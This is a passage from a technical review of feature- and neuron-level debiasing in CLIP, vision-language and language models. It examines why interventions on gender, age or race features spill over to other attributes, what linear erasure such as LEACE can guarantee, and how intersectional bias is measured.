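
More important heads have larger weights w_h. Suppose a neuron contributes 0.8 normally, 0.3 without one head and 0.9 without another, and the two heads have equal weight. The first drop is 0.5 and the second counts as 0 because the contribution rises, so the score is 0.25. A neuron therefore can't get a high score just by being very active.

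Wang and colleagues found that important neurons shared by several tasks had a larger influence than those specific to one task, especially when question answering was one of the tasks. If social attributes behave the same way, the neurons that most affect gender bias would often also matter for age or for recognizing objects. Leaving shared neurons out of an intervention would then make it more specific but weaker.

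That comparison is limited because a task is much broader than a concept. Answering a question and writing a caption about the same photograph both require recognizing what is in it, so the two tasks will inevitably share some neurons. A closer test would keep the task the same and compare the neurons used for questions about gender with those used for questions about age.

### Steering groups of visual features

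One feature may be too small a unit to control a concept in a generative VLM. In *SAE++*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a second SAE on the decoder vectors of the first to group related features, for example putting those for trucks and jeeps in a group for vehicles. They then raised or lowered all the features in a group at once in Qwen3-VL-4B and used four language models to judge whether the concept had appeared in the model's answer or disappeared from it. They tested ten concepts with 100 pictures each.

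| Features changed | Concept appeared | Concept disappeared |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.6% | 0.0% |
| Random concepts | 11.1% | 12.4% |
| Matching group from a Matryoshka SAE | 40.9% | 23.6% |
| Best single SAE++ feature | 59.9% | 34.1% |
| Whole SAE++ group | 71.0% | 40.1% |

Removing a concept, which is what matters for reducing bias, worked less well than adding one. Pushing a whole group of features in the opposite direction still left the concept in about 60% of the answers. The model may have other features for the same concept, or the language model may infer it from the rest of the scene.

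The random control also shows how much of an apparent removal can come from general disturbance. Changing random concepts made the target disappear in 12.4% of cases, almost a third of the rate for the SAE++ group and more than half the rate for the Matryoshka group. The DeBiasLens tests on generative models have no such control, so their results may include some of this disturbance. The random changes barely affected how often a concept appeared, so adding and removing concepts need separate controls.

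These success rates cover only the target concept. If steering the "table" group also removed the chairs from a description, the judges would still count it as a success. Changing a whole group alters more of the vector than changing one feature, so the method with the higher success rate may also affect other concepts more. Scoring the same answers for several untargeted concepts, with the random groups as a baseline, would show whether this happens.

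## Why do effects reach other attributes?

Switching off CLIP's age features also changed the gender and race makeup of its search results, and the attention head L23H4 was among those selected for both gender and age. Such spillover has at least four possible causes. The removed direction may overlap with another concept's direction, the people in the image collection may differ in several attributes at once, the SAE may divide concepts badly, or later parts of the network may respond to the change. These causes can act together, but they require different tests and remedies.

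### Overlapping directions

Before CLIP normalizes the image embedding, switching off feature j changes an image's score for a text vector t by −αz_j⟨d_j, t⟩, where z_j is the feature's value and d_j is its decoder vector. If the feature is active, the score stays the same only if d_j is perpendicular to t.

Suppose α is 1, a feature has the value 2 and the decoder vector (0.8, 0.6), and the text vectors are (1, 0) for "woman" and (0, 1) for "older person". Switching the feature off subtracts (1.6, 1.2) from the picture's vector, which lowers the score for "woman" by 1.6 and the score for "older person" by 1.2. If the vector for "older person" were (−0.6, 0.8) instead, its dot product with the decoder vector would be −0.48 + 0.48 = 0, and switching the feature off would not change the score for "older person".

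Turning off a feature can change a concept's score even when their vectors are at right angles, because CLIP divides the dot product by the length of the picture's vector. Suppose a picture's vector is (1.0, 2.0), the sum of the feature's contribution (1.6, 1.2) and a remainder of (−0.6, 0.8). Its dot product with the "older person" vector, (−0.6, 0.8), stays at 1.0 when the feature is turned off. But the picture vector's length falls from 2.24 to 1, so the cosine similarity rises from 0.45 to 1.00. This example is extreme because one feature makes up most of the vector, but a smaller effect can occur in any picture where the feature is active. Pictures without the feature keep their old scores, so the ranking for "older person" can shift.

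In a dictionary of 4,096 features for 512-dimensional vectors, at most 512 decoder vectors can be at right angles to one another, so some must overlap, as in any case of superposition, though the overlap can be small. The cosine similarity between two random directions in 512 dimensions typically has a magnitude of about 0.04 (1/√512), so a much larger value between a gender feature's decoder vector and the embedding of a text about age would suggest a learned connection.

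One could remove the overlap by subtracting the part of the decoder vector that lies along the protected text. If the protected text is "older person" at (0, 1), the decoder vector (0.8, 0.6) becomes (0.8, 0), and switching it off still lowers the score for "woman" by 1.6. This works less well if the two texts point in similar directions. With "older person" at (0.6, 0.8), the adjusted vector is only (0.224, −0.168), and the effect on "woman" shrinks from 1.6 to about 0.45. The method also protects only the texts listed in advance.

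To test whether overlap explains a spillover, researchers could predict each picture's score change from the formula and compare it with the measured change. They could also use a check from *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (Kousar and Zia, 2026), which replaced the output of one block of an image classifier with its average, then made a second change of the same length at the same place, but with its numbers shuffled. On 50,000 ImageNet photographs, the two changes lowered the accuracy of the smallest MambaVision model almost equally, with an average difference between −0.044 and +0.016 percentage points (90% interval). In DeiT-Small, an attention-only model, the real change lowered accuracy by up to 4.2 points more than the shuffled one, so the test can detect cases where the content of the change matters.

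The same check could be applied to a gender feature in CLIP. If intervening with a shuffled copy of its decoder vector changed age skew just as much, the cause would be the size of the intervention rather than an overlap between gender and age.

If a feature is more active for people in their twenties, zeroing it can change the age skew of search results even when the search doesn't mention age, as in "A photo of a CEO".

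### Who is in the collection

A feature that responds only to people in their twenties can change the gender balance of the results even if it carries no information about gender. Suppose a search returns 100 pictures:

| Age | Men before | Women before | Men after | Women after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twenties | 40 | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| Other ages | 20 | 20 | 35 | 35 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 55 | 45 |

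Switching off the feature removes half of the men and half of the women in their twenties, and 15 men and 15 women of other ages take their place. The number of men falls from 60 to 55, so this intervention on age nearly halves gender MaxSkew (multiplied by 100), from 18.2 to 9.5.

If n pictures are replaced, and the share of men is p among the removed pictures and q among the replacements, the number of men changes by n(q − p). Here the change is 30 × (0.50 − 0.67) = −5. If two-thirds of the people in their twenties had been women, the same intervention would have added five men. A list that started with 55 men would then have ended with 60, doubling the gender skew.

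A simple way to test whether a feature depends on gender is to compare the gender ratio within each age group before and after the intervention. In the example, there are two men for every woman in their twenties both before and after, as expected if the feature does not depend on gender. A shift to one to one would have meant that the feature treated men and women of the same age differently. The test needs no new photographs, only the age and gender of the people in each list. It could help separate the two explanations An and colleagues give for the effect of age features on gender skew, which are a correlation in the data and gender skew in the age features themselves.

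A correlation in the data used to train CLIP or the SAE can shape the directions and features themselves, and balancing the search collection afterwards won't change them.

### Features that are too narrow or too broad

An SAE may have no single feature for "man" even if CLIP represents the concept clearly. In feature splitting, a larger dictionary replaces one general feature with several narrow ones, such as features for young men, older men and men with beards. Switching off one of these affects only some men.

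In feature absorption, a general feature remains but fails to activate on some of the inputs it should cover. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) demonstrated this in language models. A feature that seemed to respond to words beginning with S did not activate on "short", which had its own feature. The decoder vector of the "short" feature already included the first-letter information, so the general feature was redundant for that word.

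The penalty on activity encourages features that combine concepts. Suppose CLIP represents "man" and "older" as perpendicular vectors m and o, each of length 1, and an older man as m + o. With a separate feature for each concept, both features have the value 1, for a total of 2. With a single feature for older men, whose decoder vector is (m + o)/√2, the value is √2, or about 1.41. The single feature reconstructs the same vector with a 29% lower penalty and one fewer active feature.

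The "man" feature then stays off for older men, so zeroing it doesn't affect them. Zeroing the "older man" feature removes age and gender together. Absorption could also interfere with the selection rule in DeBiasLens, which requires a feature to be active in 90% of a group's images. If narrower features replace the "man" feature in 15% of men's images, it can be active in at most 85% of them, and the rule rejects it.

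The Matryoshka SAE that An and colleagues use should reduce this problem. Its objective also requires small groups of features to reconstruct the vector without the rest of the dictionary, so a general feature in a small group can't rely on a narrow one outside it. But this objective doesn't stop a single feature from combining two concepts that usually occur together.

The evidence from vision-language models concerns mixed features more than absorption. Besides the CelebA feature for women that also represented hairstyle, An and colleagues found one that combined "male" with "practice" in an SAE trained on short biographies. They also found that larger dictionaries generally contained more features that passed their selection rule. Splitting could explain this, but larger dictionaries could also have found concepts that smaller ones missed.

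Researchers could test whether the SAE dictionary causes spillover by training several SAEs with different sizes and random starts on the same CLIP vectors. If the spillover varies a lot between them, it comes at least partly from the dictionary. Spillover that stays the same more likely comes from CLIP or the image collection. To look for absorption, researchers could collect pictures of men in which a classifier easily recognizes gender but the "man" feature is off, then check which active features have decoder vectors that point toward "man".

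### Later layers that respond to the change

When researchers remove a component from a language model, later components sometimes make up for part of the loss. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, observed this after removing whole attention layers. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, then studied single attention heads on ordinary text. They measured each head's direct effect, which is how much its output raises the score of the correct next word without passing through other components. They defined

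$$\text{self-repair}=\Delta\text{logit}-\Delta\text{DE}$$

where Δlogit is the change in the correct word's score after the intervention and ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect. If a head contributes 0.5 and replacing its output lowers the score by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

In a test of Pythia-1B on a million tokens, later parts of the model compensated for interventions on many heads, but usually only partly. The amount of compensation varied greatly between tokens, and sometimes the correct word's score even rose after the intervention.

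Part of the repair comes from a step that rescales the model's final vector. Removing a head often makes the vector shorter, and the rescaling then enlarges everything that remains. With S and S′ for the scaling factors before and after, Rushing and Nanda derive

$$\Delta\text{logit}=\Big(\frac{S}{S'}-1\Big)\text{logit}+\frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

Suppose the correct word's score is 10 and the removed head contributed 0.5. If S/S′ is only 1.02, the score changes by 0.20 − 0.51 = −0.31, so rescaling alone offsets almost two-fifths of the loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this mechanism offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, but they treat the figure as a rough guide. CLIP's division by vector length works similarly, so part of this effect could occur in an image search even if no later neuron responds.

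Another part of the effect comes from neurons that normally counteract the removed component. Suppose one component adds x to a word's score and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7x. Removing the component also stops the subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.3x.

Later neurons can spread an effect to another attribute. For example, a component might carry only gender, but a later neuron that reacts to it might also lower the score for "older person" by 0.2x. Removing the component would then raise that score by 0.2x, although the component's own direction has nothing to do with age.

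Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that such counterweights explain self-repair better than backup components that switch on after damage. They asked four language models whether statements were true or false, and weakened the main neurons behind the verdict by degrees. If λ is 1 for the normal signal, 0 for no signal and −1 for the opposite one, a later unit's contribution to the verdict was close to a straight line:

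$$E_r(\lambda)=\text{own}_r+\gamma_r\lambda$$

A backup that switched on at some level of damage would instead produce a flat line followed by a rise. Of 81 later units, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Ahmad and colleagues classified 52 of these as counterweights, which have a negative slope, and 16 as relays, which have a positive slope and contribute less as the signal shrinks. They had selected units whose weights were visibly linked to words for truth or falsity, so the proportions don't describe neurons in general. They also found that rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the response they audited, which suggests that the importance of rescaling depends heavily on the task and the measure.

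Some components have a clear effect only when others are missing. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) finds them by removing the main components for a task and then measuring the rest again. In CLIP, researchers could switch off the gender features and measure which other components then affect gender more. They could also hold later components at their normal values during the intervention. If the change in age skew disappeared, the later components' response would be the cause of the spillover.

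Evidence for compensation in VLMs is less direct. In *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, Takishita, Gala and colleagues (2025) studied LLaVA-type models that had to identify parts of objects, such as a cat's ear. They blocked attention between the image patches showing the part and the rest of the picture. Blocking it only in the language model made little difference to performance, while blocking it in both the CLIP encoder and the language model caused a large drop. When they blocked it only in the encoder, the language model recovered most of the loss, so it did work that it hardly needed to do when the encoder was intact.

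Takishita and colleagues found compensation between a VLM's vision encoder and its language model, but they blocked attention rather than removing neurons, and they did not study social attributes. A language model could plausibly compensate in a similar way by inferring gender from hair and clothing after an intervention on the encoder's gender features, but no experiment described here has tested this.

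Other findings show redundancy, which is easy to confuse with self-repair. In *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026), switching off 21 attention heads together in Qwen-VL 7B reversed some of the model's answers. In 85.5% of those cases, switching off any single head did not reverse the answer. The figure for PaliGemma 3B was 35.3%. Similarly, Kousar and Zia found that removing all blocks of one type from MambaVision did 3.7 to 8.4 times as much damage as the individual removals added together. Several components may carry the same information all along, without any of them changing when another is removed.

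Where the intervention is made also matters. DeBiasLens changes the output of the encoder's last layer, so in a CLIP search there are few later components that the change could affect. For ordinary neurons, *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP* finds the strongest indirect effects just before the layers that contribute most directly to the output. The effect of an intervention there passes through those layers and, in a generative VLM, through the whole language model as well.

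### What linear erasure can guarantee

Even with perfect features, it may not be possible to isolate one attribute from another that is correlated with it. *LEACE: Perfect linear concept erasure in closed form* (Belrose et al., 2023) formalizes the conflict between erasing one attribute and leaving the rest unchanged. Its method gives every group the same average vector while making the smallest possible average squared change to the vectors.

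Equal averages are enough for a strong guarantee. A linear classifier calculates a score w·x + b. For a convex loss L, such as the logistic loss used to train many classifiers, Jensen's inequality gives

$$\mathbb E\big[L(w\cdot x+b,\,g)\mid g\big]\;\ge\;L\big(w\cdot\mu+b,\,g\big)$$

where g is the group and μ is the average vector that all groups now share. The right-hand side is the loss from giving everyone the same score. So no linear classifier can have a lower average loss than one that ignores the picture.

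An invented collection of 100 people illustrates the problem. Each person has a vector whose first number represents gender and whose second represents age. Among the men, 60% are older, compared with 40% of the women.

| Group | People | Original vector | Gender number set to zero | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older men | 30 | (1, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 0.8) |
| Older women | 20 | (−1, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1.2) |
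| Younger men | 20 | (1, −1) | (0, −1) | (0, −1.2) |
| Younger women | 30 | (−1, −1) | (0, −1) | (0, −0.8) |

Setting the gender number to zero leaves age unchanged, so it isolates gender perfectly in the geometric sense. But the average age value is 0.2 for men and −0.2 for women, so guessing "man" for every older person and "woman" for every younger one would be right 60% of the time. To remove this clue, LEACE must change age: it subtracts 0.2 from every man's age value and adds 0.2 to every woman's, which makes both averages zero.

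No linear method can perfectly erase one attribute and perfectly preserve another if the two are correlated in the population. Suppose 60% of men and 40% of women are older, and that after gender is erased, a linear score still equals 1 for every older person and 0 for every younger one. The score would average 0.6 for men and 0.4 for women, but perfect erasure requires the two averages to be equal.

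The guarantee is also narrower than the word "erasure" suggests. After LEACE, the four groups in the table have four different values, so a nonlinear classifier can still identify everyone's gender. Even a simple cutoff that labels everyone with a value above 1 a woman and everyone else a man does better than chance, getting 70 of the 100 people right. This is possible because accuracy, unlike the logistic loss, isn't convex. The averages are also equal only in the population used to calculate the change, so the guarantee wouldn't hold for a collection with a different mix of ages.

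These limits of LEACE show that "remove gender and leave age alone" can mean two things. A designer can leave age values unchanged and accept that they still give some information about gender, or remove that information and accept some change in the age values. For search results, the first option is closer to isolation as defined here.

### Stereotypes and facts in the same neurons

Correlation can also connect two kinds of knowledge about a single attribute. *GKnow* (Veloso and Schütze, 2026) tested whether language models use the same neurons for gender stereotypes and for facts about gender. In a factual prompt such as "The woman is nice, isn't", the next word should be "she". A stereotypical prompt replaces "woman" with "nurse", and a model that answers "she" is relying on a stereotype.

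They built 91,490 prompts of this kind and used 6,992, divided into separate sets for finding neurons and for testing. In Llama-3.1-8B and Olmo-7B, they found the neurons that contributed most to stereotypical answers using integrated gradients, the same type of score that Liu and colleagues used for BERT. They then switched off the top 10 or 50. The table gives the average probability of the expected answer. Ideally, this would fall for stereotypes and stay the same for facts.

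| Model | Intervention | Stereotypical answer | Factual answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | None | 67.7% | 91.5% |
| Llama | 50 random neurons set to zero | 67.7% | 91.5% |
| Llama | Top 10 stereotype neurons set to zero | 63.6% | 90.1% |
| Llama | Top 50 stereotype neurons set to zero | 47.0% | 79.9% |
| Llama | Top 50 stereotype neurons set to their average | 61.5% | 88.2% |
| Olmo | None | 63.7% | 90.1% |
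| Olmo | Top 50 stereotype neurons set to their average | 49.8% | 57.5% |

In Llama, zeroing 50 neurons lowered the probability of stereotypical answers by 20.6 points and that of factual answers by 11.6. The model preferred the right answer on every factual prompt before the intervention, but got about 10% wrong afterwards (apparently 19 of 182, judging by the published percentages). In Olmo, setting the neurons to their average values harmed factual answers more than twice as much as stereotypical ones.

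In Llama, the lost probability went to neutral answers rather than to the other gender. On stereotypical prompts, the probability of a neutral answer such as "they" or "person" rose from 3.4% to 29.2%, while the probability of the opposite gender fell from 28.9% to 23.8%. The intervention seems to have made the model less likely to use gendered words in general. It would look successful on a test that contains only stereotypes, which is why Veloso and Schütze recommend testing factual gender too.

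They also tried to separate the stereotype from factual knowledge by keeping only neurons that appeared in the stereotype set and in none of the factual sets. Zeroing the top 50 of these preserved factual knowledge, but it made the stereotypical answer slightly more likely, by 0.3 points, and reversed no preferences. The neurons that could reduce the stereotype were therefore mostly those shared with the factual sets.

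Similar evidence comes from comparing circuits, the sets of connections a model relies on for a task. Llama's circuit for judging gender from a stereotyped occupation or trait could fully reproduce the model's performance at judging gender from a pronoun.

This is good evidence of overlap in these two models, although the random neurons may have been much less active than the selected ones. It doesn't prove the overlap is unavoidable. Integrated gradients scores how much a neuron supports an answer, so a neuron that helps produce the word "she" will score high for both "woman" and "nurse". The link between "nurse" and "she" may lie in earlier neurons that this ranking misses. Veloso and Schütze tested ordinary neurons in language models, so the result may not hold for SAE features in an image encoder.

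### Could better data or features reduce the overlap?

Stricter selection can reduce some side effects. *Neuron-Level Interventions for Gendered and Gender-Neutral Generation in Language Models* (You, Nikeghbal and Diesner, 2026) looks for separate feminine, masculine and neutral neurons. The score combines three measures of how much more a neuron responds to one category than to the other two: the difference in average activation relative to its variation, the difference in how often it is active, and the difference relative to the other categories' average. A neuron must pass thresholds on several criteria and can belong to only one category.

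They asked the models to rewrite sentences in a given gender form and switched off the neurons for the other two forms. If the neurons are specific, words of the requested form should stay as common or become more so, and the others should become rarer. For feminine rewrites by Qwen2.5-7B on the larger of their two datasets, the changes in each type's share of all words were:

| Selection method | Feminine words | Masculine words | Neutral words |
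|---|---|---|---|
| Highest activation, overlaps removed (sNeuron-TST) | −3.80 points | −0.09 | +2.14 |
| Lowest entropy (LAPE) | −4.00 points | +0.07 | +0.23 |
| Combined score | +0.17 points | −0.04 | −0.09 |

Switching off the neurons that the two older methods identified as masculine and neutral removed many feminine words. Using the combined score avoided this, and the pattern was similar for masculine rewrites. Two human annotators judged that 99.0% and 94.4% of the rewrites had the right gender form, up from 85.4% and 86.9% without the intervention.

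The improvement in specificity may partly reflect a weaker intervention, because the requested form never increased by more than 0.89 points in any test. When Llama produced neutral rewrites on the smaller dataset, all three changes rounded to zero. On the larger dataset, keeping only Llama's neutral neurons made neutral words slightly rarer. You et al. acknowledge that they did not solve the neutral case. They measured leakage between forms of gender, not from gender to age or race.

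Better training data for the SAE may also help. After looking at the top-activating examples, An and colleagues judged that features from FairFace represented mostly social attributes, whereas those from CelebA and the biographies mixed in other content. However, FairFace still produced gender-skewed age features.

Each remedy addresses only some of the causes. A better dictionary can separate features that a poor one merged, but it can't change the angle between CLIP's own directions for two concepts. Balanced data can remove the conflict between erasing one attribute and preserving another. If the invented collection had 25 people in each of its four groups, LEACE would set the gender number to zero and leave every age value unchanged. But if the system then searched a collection in which more of the men were older, changing the mix of ages in its results could still change the mix of genders.

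## What do these interventions do for people who belong to several groups at once?

An intersectional group is a group of people who share two or more attributes, such as older women. The experiments on CLIP's features score gender, age and race separately. A search can do well on all these scores and still return hardly anyone from a particular intersectional group.

### Balance on each attribute and on their combinations

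Suppose a search returns 100 pictures:

| | Women | Men | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Older | 5 | 45 | 50 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

Half the people are women and half are young, so MaxSkew is 0 for both gender and age. But each of the four joint groups has a target of 25%, and young women make up 45%. The joint MaxSkew is therefore ln(0.45/0.25) = 0.588, or 58.8 after multiplying by 100.

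An intervention on gender could produce this result and look like a complete success. Suppose the search originally returned 20 young women, 20 older women, 30 young men and 30 older men. The gender and joint scores were both 18.2, and the age score was 0. After the intervention, the gender and age scores are both 0, but the joint score has more than tripled and the number of older women has fallen from 20 to 5.

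The reverse can't happen, because balance on the joint groups guarantees balance on each attribute. If no joint group exceeds its target by more than a factor c, then for any group a of one attribute,

$$p_a=\sum_b p_{ab}\;\le\;c\sum_b q_{ab}=c\,q_a$$

The joint MaxSkew is therefore never lower than the score for either attribute, and it can be much higher. With equal targets, search results that are exactly balanced on gender and on race can still have a joint score of 69.3 (100 × ln 2) if everyone of one race in the results has the same gender.

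Switching off features for gender and age may not fix such a pattern. Let G be 1 for women and −1 for men, and A be 1 for young people and −1 for older people. A picture's score for a query can then depend on both attributes and on their product:

$$s=b_0+b_1G+b_2A+b_3GA$$

If b₁ and b₂ are 0 and b₃ is 0.1, young women and older men get a bonus of 0.1, and everyone else gets a penalty of 0.1. Removing everything that depends only on G or only on A leaves this ranking unchanged.

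A feature for "young woman" would include the product term, but the DeBiasLens rule would probably reject it. The feature would be active only for young women, who make up well under the 90% of women or of young people that the rule requires. Switching off only this feature could also make the results skewed on both gender and age. If that lowered young women's scores from 0.1 to −0.1, older men alone would have the highest scores.

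### Switching off several sets of features together

An and colleagues switched off the gender, age and race features of CLIP's image encoder separately and in every combination. The table below gives the changes in MaxSkew in points. Its first row shows the effect of random features at a mixing weight of 0.6, based on scores from the cross-attribute experiment.

| Features off | Gender skew | Age skew | Race skew |
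|---|---|---|---|
| Random | −7.8 | −5.4 | −1.2 |
| Gender | −8.0 | −5.6 | −1.3 |
| Age | −8.1 | −18.0 | −3.1 |
| Race | −7.9 | −6.3 | −6.4 |
| Gender and age | −11.3 | −18.7 | −4.1 |
| Gender and race | −10.7 | −7.4 | −6.4 |
| Age and race | −11.2 | −19.5 | −11.7 |
| Gender, age and race | −11.4 | −19.5 | −12.0 |

Switching off the features for any single attribute lowered gender skew by about 8 points, and switching off random features lowered it by nearly as much. The separate reductions don't add up to the reduction from switching off all three sets together. For gender skew, the separate reductions total 24.0 points, more than the 21.9 points of skew in unmodified CLIP, while the combined reduction was 11.4 points.

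Most of that mismatch arises because each separate run includes the effect of passing the vector through the SAE, so adding three runs counts that effect three times. The prediction improves if we count the effect once, using the random row to estimate it. For all three sets together, the predicted reductions are then 8.4 points for gender, 19.1 for age and 8.4 for race.

| Features off | Gender skew, predicted and measured | Age skew, predicted and measured | Race skew, predicted and measured |
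|---|---|---|---|
| Gender and age | −8.3, −11.3 | −18.2, −18.7 | −3.2, −4.1 |
| Gender and race | −8.1, −10.7 | −6.5, −7.4 | −6.5, −6.4 |
| Age and race | −8.2, −11.2 | −18.9, −19.5 | −8.3, −11.7 |
| Gender, age and race | −8.4, −11.4 | −19.1, −19.5 | −8.4, −12.0 |

The effects on age skew were close to additive, but gender skew fell about 3 points further than an additive effect would predict in every combination, including the one that left the gender features on. Race skew fell more than 3 points further than predicted when both the age and race features were off.

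Several sets of features may each carry some information about gender, so that removing one has little effect while another remains. The extra reduction could also come from changing more of the vector, or from a difference in settings between the single and combined runs. A control that switches off the same number of randomly chosen active features would help separate these explanations. In any case, adding the gender features to the age and race features lowered gender skew by only another 0.2 points.

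An and colleagues call these results "intersectional fairness" and conclude that their method effectively controls intersectional bias. As support, they say that age skew falls more with age features than with race features, more still with both, and most with all three. The last two values are both 19.5, so the last increase is at most a rounding difference. The main problem is that every column measures only one attribute, so none shows how often the search returns, for example, older Black women.

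Based on the published scores, joint skew for gender and race could have fallen or risen. With all three sets off, race skew is about 50.2 (62.2 − 12.0). The joint score must be at least that high, and it could be as high as 119.5 (50.2 + 69.3) if everyone from the most over-represented race in the results has the same gender. For unmodified CLIP, the same calculation gives a range of 62.2 to 131.5. FairFace labels every photograph with gender, age and race, so researchers could calculate the joint scores from the existing result lists without running another intervention.

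In their discussion of limitations, An and colleagues write that their method assumes a small set of neurons can cleanly separate social attributes, and that intersectional biases may need other structures, such as hierarchical or multi-branch SAEs. They tested neither type of SAE. A hierarchical SAE might have a general feature for women and a more specific one for older women beneath it, but researchers would still need to select the specific feature and measure its effect on older women.

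### Joint bias in unmodified CLIP

Measuring these effects directly requires pictures of every combination of attributes in comparable scenes, which few collections of real photographs have. For *SocialCounterfactuals*, Howard, Madasu and colleagues (2023) generated such pictures with Stable Diffusion. Each set shows the same occupation in nearly the same scene, and only the person's attributes change. A set for race and gender has 12 pictures, one for each combination of six races and two genders. After filtering, the collection had about 171,000 pictures, including some that vary physical characteristics such as body type.

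Howard and colleagues searched the pictures of each occupation with a neutral phrase, such as "A construction worker", and calculated MaxSkew for the joint groups in the top 12 results. Each of the 12 groups has a target of one picture, so the score is the natural logarithm of the number of pictures from the most common group. On a held-out fifth of the occupations, the average scores for race and gender were:

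| Model | Original | After fine-tuning on joint groups |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 1.02 | 0.77 |
| ALIP | 1.40 | 1.16 |
| FLAVA | 0.98 | 0.79 |

(These scores are not multiplied by 100. ALIP and FLAVA are other models trained on images and text.)

CLIP's score of 1.02 corresponds to between two and three pictures from the most common group, which is about what chance alone would produce. Drawing 12 pictures at random from a large pool split equally among 12 groups would usually yield two or three from the most common group, and the average MaxSkew would be about 1.02. CLIP's average is therefore weak evidence of a joint bias. ALIP's score of 1.40 is well above the chance level.

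Fine-tuning brought CLIP's skew below that of a random draw. This is possible because the pictures come in matched sets, with one picture from each group, so a model that ranks mainly by scene may retrieve most of a single set. The original CLIP model seems to do this for some occupations, since it had no skew for several of them, whereas a random draw would include all 12 groups only about once in 19,000 attempts.

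The same caution applies to the most striking example, in which CLIP retrieved slightly more women than men for "doctor" but no Black women. In a random set of 12 pictures, any given group would be missing 35% of the time, and about four of the 12 groups would be missing on average. A list of several hundred pictures would give better evidence.

In a more convincing comparison from the same study, Howard and colleagues measured gender skew separately within each race and averaged it over occupations. CLIP's gender skew was nearly twice as high for pictures of Indian people as for pictures of Latino people. Chance should affect each race about equally, so it does not readily explain a gap this large. A gender intervention that had the same effect on everyone would leave part of this gap.

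The fine-tuned CLIP model was also less skewed on real photographs. Its average score on PATA, one of the collections that An and colleagues used, fell from 0.323 to 0.283. That score covers single attributes, so training on joint groups also helped with those. But it lowered accuracy on ImageNet, a large object-recognition test, from 59.25% to 55.38%. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, however, and doesn't show which neurons carry a joint bias.

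Generated pictures may also contain artifacts that affect the model's ranking. *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* (2026) raises this concern about earlier collections and instead edits only the faces in real photographs. It varies race and gender while keeping clothing and background the same, then asks VLMs to compare two people, choose between categories or recommend a salary. This design suits tests of neuron-level interventions because a change in the answer can't come from a different background. PAIRS, which An and colleagues used only to measure gender skew, also has parallel images that vary in both race and gender.

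### When reducing one bias increases another

Studies of other kinds of model have looked more systematically at how reducing one bias affects the rest. Shukla, Chinchure and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigate One, Skew Another?*, studied image generators, which produce pictures from text. Their tool, BiasConnect, predicts what would happen to one attribute if a generator were balanced on another. To estimate how balancing ethnicity affects gender, it works as follows:

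1. The generator produces 48 pictures from a neutral prompt, such as "A photo of an athlete".
2. It produces another 48 for each ethnic group, with the group named in the prompt.
3. A model that answers questions about images labels the gender of the person in every picture.
4. BiasConnect combines the pictures for all ethnic groups in equal numbers and compares their gender balance with that of the original pictures.

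The measure of imbalance is the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest amount of probability one would have to move, multiplied by how far it moves, to turn one distribution into another. Shukla and colleagues scale it so that 0 means a perfect match with the target and 1 means complete bias. The sensitivity of attribute y to balancing attribute x is

$$IS_{xy}=\overline w_y^{\,\text{before}}-\overline w_y^{\,x\text{ balanced}}$$

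A positive sensitivity means that balancing x also improves y, and a negative one means that it makes y worse. Suppose 60% of the original athletes are men and the target is an equal split between two groups. The scaled distance from the target is 0.10/0.50 = 0.20. If 75% of the athletes are men after balancing by ethnicity, the distance rises to 0.50 and the sensitivity is 0.20 − 0.50 = −0.30. In one real case with athletes, the sensitivity was −0.40 because the generator showed most South Asian athletes as men.

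The generator's gender balance differs by ethnicity, so changing the ethnic mix also changes the overall gender balance. Changing the mix of ages in a CLIP search can have a similar effect.

To measure how often such effects occur, Shukla and colleagues applied a debiasing method, ITI-GEN, to Stable Diffusion 1.4 for 26 occupations and eight attributes, one at a time. They found a negative effect in 29.4% of cases, but they counted every value below zero, however small. With 48 pictures, the share of a group that makes up about half of them typically varies by 7 percentage points by chance. Even if debiasing one attribute had no effect on the others, roughly half of the measured changes would be negative. The 29.4% figure is therefore weak evidence of how often the method causes real harm.

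BiasConnect's predictions are more informative. They had an average correlation of 0.65 with the changes measured after debiasing with ITI-GEN, so they are useful for deciding what to check, though they would miss many effects. The correlation was 0.95 when the researchers debiased the generator by adding group names to the prompts, but they expected close agreement because BiasConnect makes its predictions with similar prompts.

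Whether a change counts as an improvement also depends on the target. In one generator, diversifying the clothes of computer programmers had a sensitivity of +0.88 when the target was equal shares of formal and informal clothing. The sensitivity was −0.79 when the target was the distribution in 48 real photographs, where informal clothing was more common.

Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025), in *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, tested whether reducing one kind of bias in a language model affects other kinds. They applied four debiasing methods to each of gender, race, religion and profession bias in ten models, and measured all four kinds of bias after each experiment. The score for the targeted bias improved significantly in 33 of 160 cases (20.6%), while the scores for the other biases worsened significantly in about 151 of 480 (31.5%).

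These counts don't show that bias itself increased in 151 cases, because the score also includes the model's ability to recognize a sensible sentence. With LMS for the percentage of sensible continuations that the model prefers to unrelated ones, and SS for the percentage of cases in which it prefers the stereotype to its opposite, the score is

$$\text{ICAT}=\text{LMS}\times\frac{\min(\text{SS},\,100-\text{SS})}{50}$$

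If LMS is 90 and SS is 60, the score is 72. If the intervention lowers LMS to 80 and leaves SS at 60, the score falls to 64 even though the preference for stereotypes hasn't changed. Coherence fell in seven of the ten models.

The average changes also suggest general damage. The profession score fell by 3.16 points when Chand and colleagues targeted profession and by 3.20 when they targeted race. If a specific link between race and profession caused the drop, one would expect the choice of target to make more difference. The researchers attribute the spillover to entangled concepts, but they did not remove random directions as a control. The religion results are also noisy because they come from only 78 test items.

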